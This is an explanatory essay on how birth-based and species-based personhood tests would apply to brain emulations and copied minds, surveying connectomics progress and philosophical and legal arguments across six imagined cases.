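# Personhood criteria for brain emulations and copied minds, proposed before any exist

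## What a brain emulation is and what a test of personhood does

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain, part by part, so that it behaves as that brain would and for the same internal reasons. Making one is informally called uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. Philosophers, lawyers and some legislators have nonetheless proposed rules for deciding whether an emulation would be a person, whether it would be the same person as the original human, and how to count it once it had been copied. Most of these proposals reuse tests that people already apply to humans, such as birth or species membership.

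Later technical work still starts from the description of brain emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's progress since then.

### From a brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive, because a wiring map shows which cells connect but not how they respond. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. The images are detailed enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and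 human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses.

Next the modellers need a rule for how each type of cell behaves. A common and very simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time and fires a pulse when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models simulate the ion channels in each part of the cell. The modellers then run all the simulated cells together, preferably inside a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements, and compare the result with the living animal.

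Building an emulation would not require anyone to understand how a whole brain produces thought. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they affect one another, would in principle be enough, and the builders might end up with no insight into how those parts give rise to consciousness. A team could therefore have a working emulation and still not know whether it was conscious. The method depends on a large assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They assume that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, whatever happens below that level makes no difference to what happens above it. If there is no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the Oxford workshop guessed that the level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations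 of chemicals inside cells.

Sandberg and Bostrom also strictly distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose one rule determines a system's next state from its current state and inputs, and another determines its outputs from its current state. A second system simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its states change by the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences would grow and no model would track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

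Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

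Slicing a brain destroys it, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat the mapping of synapses as inherently destructive. A non-destructive scan would have to capture the same detail from a living brain. Hospital brain imaging, such as fMRI, leaves the patient unharmed but cannot pick out individual neurons. Light scatters in tissue, which limits cell-by-cell imaging in mice to roughly the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Electrode probes in neurosurgical patients have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time, out of 86 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss non-destructive scanning in an appendix, and it remains a thought experiment. It still matters to the philosophy because it would let the original person live alongside the emulation, and both could then claim to be the original.

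### The technology at the end of 2026

Complete maps exist only for small animals. In 2024 FlyWire, a consortium that proofreads fly brain data, published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 Berg, Beckett and colleagues added a map of a male, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, gives a total of 166,691 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male map as the largest brain map to date, and according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The table compares the fly with four other species, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues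 for those four.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 167,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
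| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

Most simulations of a whole mapped brain so far have been of flies. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, released by Eon Systems in March 2026, describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that steers a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The company acknowledges the model's limits. A handful of neurons stand in for the more than one thousand that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and they act on controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate walking. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger. Much of the fly-like behaviour in the video therefore owes little to the brain model.

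In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran an untrained network of 172,433 cells, covering brain and nerve cord, and joined it to a simulated body by two fixed rules. The simulated fly got around obstacles to reach 95% of the odour sources. When the team shuffled which neurons connect to which, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the figure fell to 18%. Replaying the same leg commands with the senses off gave 2%. The measured wiring therefore carries real information about behaviour, but it also leaves a lot out. Only seven of fifteen pathways with known functions behaved as they do in the animal, by criteria the team had set beforehand. One signal failed to pass because the living fly sends it largely through an electrical synapse, which the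 map does not record. Any odour also activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's odour-memory centre, against 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the team turned down one class of synapse.

Both projects aim to reproduce what flies in general do. An emulation of an individual has to meet a stricter condition. Sandberg and Bostrom state that its activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain.

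Nearly everything needed to emulate a human brain is missing. The imaged cubic millimetre of human cortex contains some 16,000 cells, and its first release included 104 that proofreaders had finished. An image of a whole human brain at similar detail would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Even a mouse brain would be expensive to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image one and another $7–21 billion to proofread it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better automatic tracing has since brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging.

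A map of the brain alone would not be enough to build an emulation, because researchers cannot yet infer from a neuron's structure how it will behave, and they do not know which biological details an emulation needs. They also have no agreed way to tell a good emulation from a bad one.

Computers have already run networks as large as a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues class such runs as feasibility studies. One Japanese model of the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time. Its connections came from statistical distributions, so it did not model any particular person's brain. Another project simulated 86 billion neurons. The phrase "digital twin" can also mislead. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting,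 and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model that only learned to predict such data would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, rather than an emulation.

### Four questions

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements of the field, from a parts list at the lowest level to an emulation of an individual brain near the top. Above that they put three more. An emulation might fill a human social role so well that friends of the original could not tell the difference. It might have conscious experiences like those of the original. Or it might be a continuation of the original, either the same person or a surviving successor. They thought it unclear how these three relate to one another or to the lower levels, and set them aside. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality.

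People who take it up often run four questions together.

One is about *moral status*. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that some treatment is wrong because of what it does to that being. Torturing a mouse wrongs the mouse, whereas smashing a borrowed laptop wrongs its owner.

Being a *person* in the moral sense requires more. A person has the full moral status that people usually give an adult human. Most people who think a mouse matters do not think it is a person, and an emulation could also matter a good deal without being a person.

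A *legal person* is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. A company can own land and sue its neighbours, although hardly anyone thinks it can suffer. Conversely, slave codes denied most legal rights to people who were persons in every moral sense.

*Personal identity* is what makes a being at one time the same individual as a being at another time. It concerns how two things are related, whereas moral status and the two kinds of personhood concern what a single thing is or what standing it has. An emulation might be a person but a new one, with no more claim to the original's house and marriage than a stranger has.

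Arguments go wrong when they confuse one question with another. For example, someone might argue that switching off an emulation harms no one because it isn't really the original person. This draws a conclusion about moral status from a claim about identity, but an emulation that is a different individual may still be harmed. Similarly, the legal personhood of companies shows that an emulation can be a legal person too, but not whether anybody would owe it anything.

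### How a test divides

A test of personhood ties the status to some feature. In the weak form, everything with the feature is a person; in the strong form, only things with the feature are persons. For example, "every human who has been born is a person" leaves open whether emulations are persons, while "only humans who have been born are persons" may exclude them all.

Five features have occurred together in almost every human so far: birth, human descent, a living body, a human psychology, and one mind to a body. There are medical exceptions. A patient who has permanently lost consciousness has a living human body but no working mind, and some conjoined twins are two minds in what is close to one body. Such cases have caused bitter disputes, but they are rare, and for ordinary purposes each of the five features identifies almost exactly the same beings. People could therefore use whichever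 was easiest to check, and lawmakers could write about the rights of "every human being" without deciding whether the phrase meant ancestry, anatomy or a kind of mind.

A faithful emulation would have a human psychology but no living body, so tests for these two features, which had always given the same result, would now give different ones. A single test may also have two meanings. For example, the question of whether an emulation was born may mean whether a mother gave birth to it, and the answer is no. It may also mean whether the life the emulation is living began with a birth, in which case the answer depends on whether the emulation is the same individual as the original.

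If a test divides in this way, its supporters must choose a reading and give a reason for the choice, which they never had to do for humans. The division does not show that the test is wrong.

### The six cases

Six imagined cases combine the features in different ways. All assume that the technology works, so that an emulation of a person has that person's memories and skills and behaves as that person would. They leave open whether the emulation is sentient, meaning capable of conscious experience, because some of the tests depend on that. The *original* is the biological human whose brain was emulated. A *copy* is one of two or more running emulations made from the same scan or from each other. Calling an emulation an *upload* takes a side, because the word implies that the original continues to exist in it.

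1. **One emulation from a scan that destroys the brain.** A woman dies on the scanning table and a single emulation starts afterwards. At no time are there two claimants to her name. This is the case closest to existing laboratory methods.

2. **An emulation whose original lives on.** The scan does no harm. The woman gets up and goes home, while an emulation starts that remembers lying down on the same table and expects to go home too.

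3. **A thousand copies running at once.** Somebody starts the same scan a thousand times. The copies are exactly alike at the first moment and then drift apart, through different experiences or mere noise, so that after a year they may disagree about politics or no longer get on.

4. **A stored scan.** The emulation is saved on a disk and is not running. Nothing happens in it, but anyone with the right computer could start it. For flies, something like the raw material of this case exists already, in wiring maps that anyone may download.

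5. **A mind blended from several scans.** Engineers combine the scans of several people into one working mind. All of its parts derive from humans, but nobody gave birth to it and it has no single original. The first map of the roundworm, published in 1986, was a composite of this kind: as Zanichelli and colleagues recount, its makers pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male.

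6. **A brain replaced part by part.** Surgeons replace a man's neurons a few at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until no biological neuron is left. He stays awake and goes to work between operations. His body is the one he was born with, and on no particular day does he become an emulation.

The last two cases stretch the definition a little, since a blended mind doesn't reproduce any single brain, and the man's new parts are devices in his skull rather than a program on a computer. That makes them useful, because each keeps something the other cases lose.

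The emulation in Cases 1 and 2 could be the same file, running on the same machine with the same inputs. A test based only on what the emulation is and does must then give the same verdict in both cases. Different verdicts would have to depend on something outside the emulation, such as how it came to exist or whether the woman is still alive.

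## Tests based on birth and origin

In most countries a person's legal existence begins at birth. Birth is a fact about a being's past, so a test based on it may give different results for two beings that are now exactly alike.

### The live-birth rule

Under the U.S. *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* (1 U.S.C. § 8), the terms "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in any Act of Congress or federal regulation include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* that is born alive, at any stage of development. An infant is born alive if it has come completely out of its mother and then breathes, has a heartbeat or a pulsing umbilical cord, or definitely moves a voluntary muscle. This applies whether or not the cord has been cut, and whether the birth followed labour, a caesarean or an abortion. In a 2000 report on an earlier version of the bill, a congressional committee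 wrote that it wanted to remove any doubt that such infants were persons, even if they were too undeveloped to survive for long.

The phrase "shall include" makes these infants persons without excluding anyone else. The drafters could have written a closed definition, as they did in the same section when they used "means" to define "born alive". Another clause leaves the status of the unborn unchanged. This is therefore a test in the weak form, and it would give little help to a judge deciding whether "person" in a federal statute covers an emulation.

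Section 1 of the *German Civil Code*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, says "The legal capacity of a human being begins on the completion of birth." Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties. The section sets out when a human being acquires it but does not define who counts as a human being. The code does not reserve legal personality for humans. A non-commercial association acquires it by entry in a court's register, and a commercial one may acquire it by state grant. This personality is less secure than the kind that comes with birth, because three quarters of the members can normally vote to dissolve an association, and the authorities can withdraw a grant if the association pursues aims other than its stated ones.

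Spain had a test in the strong form until 2011. *La modificación del criterio de adquisición de la personalidad civil* (Florensa i Tomàs, 2012) traces how it ended. Under article 30 of the Civil Code of 1889, a foetus counted as born for civil purposes only if it had a human figure and lived for twenty-four hours fully separated from its mother. The waiting period had to do with inheritance. Suppose a man died without a will, and his widow then gave birth to a baby who lived for an hour. If the baby counted as a person, it inherited from its father and the widow inherited from the baby. Otherwise, the estate could go to the man's parents, which the drafters preferred. In 2010, 281 babies in Spain were born alive and died within a day, and officials filed such births with the miscarriages.

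Since July 2011, article 30 of the Spanish Civil Code has granted personality at the moment of live birth, once the child is completely separated from the womb. The new wording doesn't specify who acquires it. Florensa i Tomàs approves of the omission. He explains that nobody missed the former "human figure" requirement because lawyers take it for granted that anything born of a woman is human, which made a separate test of species unnecessary.

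Birth is partly a matter of definition. On Florensa i Tomàs's reading, birth in Spanish law is complete when the umbilical cord is cut, but the American text makes the cord irrelevant. Article 29 of the Spanish Civil Code, the subject of *El artículo 29 del Código Civil y la situación jurídica del concebido* (2014), treats a conceived child as already born wherever this benefits the child, provided that it is born later. A legislature could write a similar legal fiction for emulations, but it would have to drop the requirement of a later birth.

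Whether it should do so depends partly on why birth mattered. Florit Fernández, who wants Spanish law to recognise the unborn as persons, argues that the live-birth requirement rests on the Roman-era scientific view that the unborn child was part of its mother's body. If so, birth mattered because it marked the arrival of a separate being, and an emulation running on its own computer would be separate from the start. But this history supports one side of a dispute about abortion, and the twenty-four-hour rule shows that lawmakers also had other concerns.

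### What else birth settles

Birth also determines a person's age and therefore when they become an adult, which in Germany is at eighteen. It determines parentage too. In German law, a child's mother is the woman who gave birth to it, and the German Civil Code measures how closely two relatives are related by the number of births between them. Many countries grant citizenship based on place of birth or the parents' citizenship. Spain's *Ley 20/2011, de 21 de julio, del Registro Civil*, the law that amended article 30, covers parentage and surnames as part of the birth entry and provides for individual records.

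Births also count people. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, but they are two births and so two persons.

These functions work poorly for emulations. If an emulation of a forty-five-year-old surgeon were started yesterday and its age counted from then, German law would treat it as a minor for the next eighteen years. The age limit makes sense for beings who grow up slowly. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that a human child needs fifteen to twenty years to mature, while a copied mind would be "born completely mature". Kinship is also hard to assign, because the law measures it by counting births. A parent and child are one birth apart, but no birth lies between the surgeon and the emulation, which would make them relatives of degree zero, a category the law does not have.

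### The six cases

The six cases come out differently under the two meanings of being born.

| Case | Did a mother give birth to it? | Is it living a life that began with a birth? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emulation, original dead | No | Yes, if the woman survives as the emulation |
| 2. Emulation, original alive | No | Disputed, since the woman is living that life too |
| 3. A thousand copies | No | Disputed, with a thousand claimants to one birth |
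| 4. Stored scan | No | Not while it is stored |
| 5. Blended mind | No | No single birth to point to |
| 6. Brain replaced part by part | Yes | Yes |

If a mother must have given birth to the being itself, only the man with the replaced brain passes. This test is easy to apply, but it won't satisfy people who hold that an artificial mind cannot be a person, because he has no biological neurons left and the live-birth rules don't take away a person's status as surgeons replace his parts. Read literally, the test would also exclude a child grown in an artificial womb, who would never leave its mother's body.

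A birth requirement could be used to decide whether a copy qualifies as a person or to count how many persons there are. If continuing the life of someone who was born is enough to qualify, a thousand copies of one person would all qualify equally. But births cannot be used to count them, because one birth has always meant one person. Twins are not a useful precedent, since they separate before birth and copies would separate decades after it. A legislature that kept the test would have to let a thousand persons share a birth certificate or choose one copy to hold it, with no basis in the birth itself for choosing among them.

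The stored scan shows none of the signs of life in the American test, and neither does a running emulation, unless a simulated heartbeat counts. The nearest equivalent to birth might be the first time somebody starts the program. But then a scan that had never run would be unborn, while a nearly identical file saved one second after the start would hold someone already born.

A mind blended from several people's scans fails the birth test under either meaning, even if it thinks and feels much as other people do. One could credit it with the births of all those people, as a child has two parents, but that would test for human descent rather than birth. Anyone who thinks it wrong to exclude such a mind needs an argument that origins do not matter.

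### The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, proposed a rule about ontogeny, which here means how a being came into existence. He wrote in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) that "A being's moral status is not affected by how it came into existence," and added that deliberate design does not reduce that status. He gave no argument for the rule there, and it is too strong as stated, because the way a being is made can affect what sort of being it becomes.

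Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence.

Parents already make deliberate choices in creating a child, such as planning the pregnancy, using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), selecting eggs or sperm, and improving the mother's diet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not believe that these choices necessarily affect the child's moral status. Even people who oppose human cloning on moral or religious grounds generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Ideas that rank people by bloodline or caste have also lost most of their support. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle extends the same reasoning to entirely artificial minds.

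The argument is weakest where it extends from these examples to emulations. A child conceived by IVF is born of a woman, and a clone would be too, so someone who believes that birth confers personhood can accept all the examples and still exclude emulations. The examples show that neither the method of conception nor the amount of planning matters, but not whether these children are equals because they have the same kind of mind or because they are all human babies.

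Bostrom and Yudkowsky's anencephalic example bears on that choice, although they use it for a different purpose. They imagine a procedure during pregnancy that causes a foetus to develop without a brain. In their view, the resulting child has a different moral status from a normal child because it has no mind, not because of the procedure. A child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status. The principle doesn't apply to the comparison with a normal child, because the two differ in functioning and experience.

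Someone who grounds status in birth will reject this description. Under section 8 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, an infant born with a beating heart but no brain is a "person" like any other infant. The example therefore illustrates the view that minds matter, and will persuade mainly those who already hold it.

Because the principle requires equal functioning and experience, it cannot show that an emulation has the status of its original until someone establishes that the emulation is conscious in the same way. It does show that identical emulations in Cases 1 and 2 have the same moral status, whether the woman died on the table or went home, even if nobody knows what that status is. For the blended mind, the answer depends largely on how strictly one reads "the same". No two humans function identically, so under a strict reading the principle would apply to almost no pair of minds, while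 a loose reading requires somebody to decide which differences matter.

### Where origin might still count

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that what a being could have been affects its moral status. On his view, a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with ordinary abilities. Two beings with equal minds would then differ in status because of how they came about, which the ontogeny principle rules out. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists Kagan's view as a possible exception to its principles against discrimination.

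Kagan's view would matter most for faulty emulations. Suppose a faulty scan yields an emulation with roughly the mental abilities of a dog. A slightly better scan would have yielded a person, so on this view the damaged emulation might rank above a dog. A successful emulation already has a person's mental abilities, so the exception, as Bostrom and Shulman describe it, gives no reason to rank it below a human.

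Bostrom and Shulman also separate equal status from equal treatment. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients, who has more to gain from it, without thinking that the older one matters less. Similarly, they suggest, the law might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds that came about in another way, in order to remove the incentive for making such copies and contain the effects. If a candidate could create a thousand supporters the night before an election, other voters would have good reason to object.

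Limiting the copies' votes would burden them though they did nothing wrong. Laws that barred children born outside marriage from inheriting also burdened children for their parents' conduct, and many countries have since abandoned those laws. The copies' case differs in one respect, because their number is itself the problem and would remain one even if the maker went to prison. Bostrom and Shulman offer all their propositions tentatively, and they mainly want their principles to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste. A temporary limit on voting is compatible with that aim, but a permanent one passed on to every later copy would come close to creating such a caste.

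### What makers owe

Another argument from origin is that whoever made an emulation may also end it, even though it might be a person in most respects. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with human-level thought and feeling that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had, since it would never have existed without him.

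The reply resembles a common defence of eating humanely raised meat. According to this defence, a steer's happy life is good for it overall, even with an early death, because the rancher would never have bred it without planning to slaughter it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with a story about a child. Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather spend their money on a boat than on raising him. They cannot easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they must pay for him until he was eighteen. Everything the robot's owner said in his defence is also true of them, yet what they did is plainly murder. The child may owe his existence to his parents, but that does not entitle them to kill him.

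This is a good answer to the claim that making a person gives the maker a right to kill that person. It does not show that any emulation is a person, because Schwitzgebel and Garza stipulate that their robot is conscious, can suffer and expects to go on living. They are unsure whether the argument fails for the steer. So the argument depends on the creature's moral status, which has to be settled on other grounds. They reply similarly to the suggestion that a maker's ownership lowers an artificial mind's status, comparing such ownership to human slavery.

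For an emulation, the debt is doubtful. If the woman in Case 1 survives as the emulation, the technicians prolonged her life rather than giving it to her, as a surgeon might, and surgeons gain no right to kill the patients they save. If the emulation is someone new, the technicians are its makers and are in the same position as Ana and Vijay.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue the opposite, that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers. In their view, anyone who deliberately creates such a being is responsible for its welfare, and must support it or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They compare the relationship to that of parent and child, though the comparison fits less well for a being with mature judgement from the beginning, as an emulation would be. An emulation would need no upbringing, but it would depend completely on whoever controlled its hardware.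 They suggest the relation of a god to its creatures as a comparison for that kind of power.

Special duties of this kind are compatible with the ontogeny principle as Bostrom and Yudkowsky understand it. Parents owe things to their own child that they don't owe to the child next door, though both children have the same moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza write that they "possibly" reject the principle, depending on its interpretation. They think social relationships may bear directly on moral status, and having been made by someone is such a relationship. The two pairs could still agree on what a maker must do.

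Who counts as the maker is less obvious. A scanning company records the brain, an operator starts the program, and the original may have asked for both. Bostrom and Shulman place the duty to consider an artificial mind's welfare on both the original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist. An operator who starts a thousand copies would then have obligations to each of them. Under Bostrom's 2001 list, makers must also provide fairly for their progeny, and they share responsibility for its actions to the extent that they controlled what it would be like. Someone who runs an unaltered scan chooses a character but doesn't design it, so they would bear less responsibility than an engineer who edited the scan first.

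The maker may also be an emulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one that wants as large a clan as possible and starts copying itself. The copies want the same thing and copy themselves too, until they can no longer pay for electricity and computing. The copying would be wrong under Bostrom's rule on provision, but the copies would already exist, and they would stop running unless the public paid for them.

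## Tests based on membership of the human species

Spanish lawmakers could drop the "human figure" requirement for personhood because everything born of a woman is human. Emulations are not born, so anyone who wants to reserve personhood for humans has to say what makes a being human.

### Three senses of "human"

Some statutes on personhood treat a being as human if its cells contain human DNA. An emulation has no cells, so it would fail this test. Technicians could store the scanned person's genome with the scan, but that would only be a record of the DNA, and nothing in the emulation would grow from it. Human DNA can't be enough for personhood, since cells cultured from a human tumour have it too. Supporters of a genetic test normally mean a whole living organism with human DNA.

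"Human" may also refer to descent. According to *Apes and the Idea of Kindred*, biologists do not define a species by a nature that its members share. On a common view, members belong because of their ancestry, even if they all have some distinctive property. An emulation has no biological parents, but its organisation comes from a human brain, so one can argue that it descends from humans through its original. "Descent" is less of a stretch here than it would be for a portrait, because an emulation reproduces the way the brain works, while a portrait reproduces only its sitter's appearance.

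Philosophers who defend a species test often base personhood on belonging to a kind whose normal members can reason, rather than on species membership itself. This covers newborns and people with severe brain damage, who cannot reason themselves. Opinion is divided on emulations because it is unclear what kind they belong to. An emulation would pass if its kind were human minds or emulations of people, whose normal members would reason, but not if its kind were computer programs, most of which do not.

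| Case | Human DNA? | Human descent? | A kind whose normal members reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Running emulations of one person | No | Arguably, through the original | Disputed |
| 4. Stored scan | No | Arguably, through the original | Disputed |
| 5. Blended mind | No | Arguably, through several originals | Disputed, and it may be the only one of its kind |
| 6. Brain replaced part by part | Yes, in the rest of his body | Yes | Yes |

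Cases 1 to 3 have the same result because none of the three senses depends on whether the woman is still alive or how many copies are running.

Human descent may not be enough to make something a human being. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, repeats the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner would have a complaint if he were served an omelette made of fertilised eggs. A human embryo is human in origin, but many people deny that it is yet a human being, and they could take the same view of a brain scan stored on a disk.

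### Loyalty to one's own species

Williams's essay defends giving people special consideration simply because they are human. Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism, but Williams thinks they misunderstand the view. He argues that humans matter more *to us*, as we would expect, not that they matter most from the point of view of the universe, which has no point of view. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking what abilities they have.

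Williams also argues that this attitude differs in structure from racism. Racists defending themselves seldom relied on the bare statement that someone was black. They added false claims about intelligence or morals. People who act on "it's a human being" usually add nothing. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the attitude innocent, but he asks its critics to justify their own criteria. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer would have us look at each individual's properties, such as self-awareness and rationality, and Williams asks why those should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, we value humanity too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument relies again on the point of view of the universe. Singer would appeal to suffering instead, and Williams replies that anyone who really took on all the world's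 suffering equally would want to destroy the planet.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove it from us, along with some of our other peculiarities. Humans who resist would be acting out of loyalty to their species, which Williams considers an ethical idea people already have. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011), about aliens who might experiment on humans, borrows his question "Which side are you on?" Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams but also quotes Singer's answer that he would be on the side that does what is right.

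An emulation might be on the human side. It would remember a human childhood, and if its original would have joined the resistance, so would the emulation. Williams holds that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue back, but that anyone who thought the same about intelligent aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem." An emulation could argue with humans from its first day, in their own language. Williams's view might justify rescuing a human before an emulation, but it does not entitle humans to decide alone what emulations are owed, or make being human a requirement for personhood. As Grau points out, being human can matter morally even if some non-human has an equal or higher status.

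The judgement of whichever side owns the computers may also be unreliable. In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) argues that powerful people tend to find it absurd when morality asks them to give up most of what they have, as an emperor of ancient China would have done. Ouyang thinks the same bias distorts human judgements about animals and is harder to correct in that case, because animals can't petition, boycott or revolt. Emulations could petition, but an operator could stop the program before anyone read the petition.

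### Neighbours who turn out to be artificial

The objection from otherness, as Schwitzgebel and Garza call it, is a harsher version of the appeal to loyalty to one's own kind. Thomas Hobbes described people without a common authority as at war with one another until they make a contract. Perhaps different species are in that condition and owe each other nothing. Or perhaps our obligations weaken from family to neighbours, fellow citizens and foreigners, and don't extend beyond our species.

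Schwitzgebel and Garza consider extreme versions of the species test plainly odious because they would permit torturing an intelligent alien for little reason. Against the milder claim that species matters at least somewhat, they describe a society in which some people are artificial and nobody knows it, not even the artificial people themselves. Some have artificial brains that work much like natural ones. Others were built from raw materials as infants and have no human ancestors. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the truth came out, and these people had the same psychology and social relationships as everyone else, it would be a cruel mistake to start treating them as lesser beings. They use the story to support their more general argument that a difference in status requires a relevant difference between the beings.

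The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. He expects that we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the case shows only that the scientific notion of species doesn't matter. The everyday concept of a human being, he argues, is older than genetics and has moral content of its own, and both halves of the population would have been human in this sense all along. He quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that this concept grows out of our responses to one another and depends little on the genetic code.

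This reply keeps a species test but drops the requirement of human DNA and, for the neighbours built from raw materials, the requirement of human descent as well. It also makes the test much less useful for excluding emulations. Still, the neighbours had faces, childhoods and friends before anyone learned what they were made of. The man whose brain was surgically replaced is in the same position, and a defender of the everyday concept could call him human without hesitation. In Case 1, some listeners might hear the voice from the server as a human being and others as a recording. If the concept grows out of people's responses, nobody can tell whether it covers emulations before people have lived with some.

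The defender could also answer that people owe the neighbours loyalty because of the life they have shared. It would be cruel to cast out an old friend, whatever the friend turned out to be. But that answer seems too weak, because it would protect only those who already had friends. If one of the artificial neighbours were a hermit whom nobody knew, turning him into property after the discovery would be hardly less cruel than casting out a friend.

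### Rational nature and the basis of moral agency

In *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity* (2008), Patrick Lee and Robert George base equal human status on a rational nature rather than on loyalty. They define a rational nature as a basic natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice. People reason to different degrees, and newborns cannot yet reason at all, so if status depended on abilities that a being could use now, some adults would have more of it than others and newborns would have very little. Lee and George argue that a being either has a rational nature or lacks it, and that humans have it from the start of their existence, even if the capacity takes years to develop or illness prevents it from developing.

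This criterion does not mention a particular species. A working emulation would appear to reason, so it would presumably have the capacity to do so. However, Lee and George are writing about living organisms, which develop their capacities from within, and they hold that human persons are such organisms. Someone who shares that view could say that an emulation only reproduces the results of reasoning and has no rational nature of its own. The dispute would then be about whether a mind needs a living body, rather than about species.

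Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a related idea, drawn from Aristotle, that artificial minds would have a different *telos*, or defining purpose, from humans. They doubt that a follower of Aristotle has to accept this idea, and they don't find it attractive unless some psychological or social difference comes with the difference in purpose. The idea is especially hard to apply to an emulation, which would wake up with the aims of the woman it was copied from. The company running the emulation might have other purposes for it, but an employer or a slaveholder might also have other purposes for a human being.

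In *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010), S. Matthew Liao bases rights on a physical attribute rather than a being's nature. He argues that a being holds rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the physical code from which the ability to act morally develops. Almost all humans have this code, including those who have not yet developed the ability or have lost it. Liao regards the code as an actual attribute rather than a mere potential, and any other species with it would also qualify. *The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) extends the idea to machines. It proposes that an artificial intelligence with the *physical* basis for moral agency would have human-level status and hold rights, and it considers how some might have a higher status.

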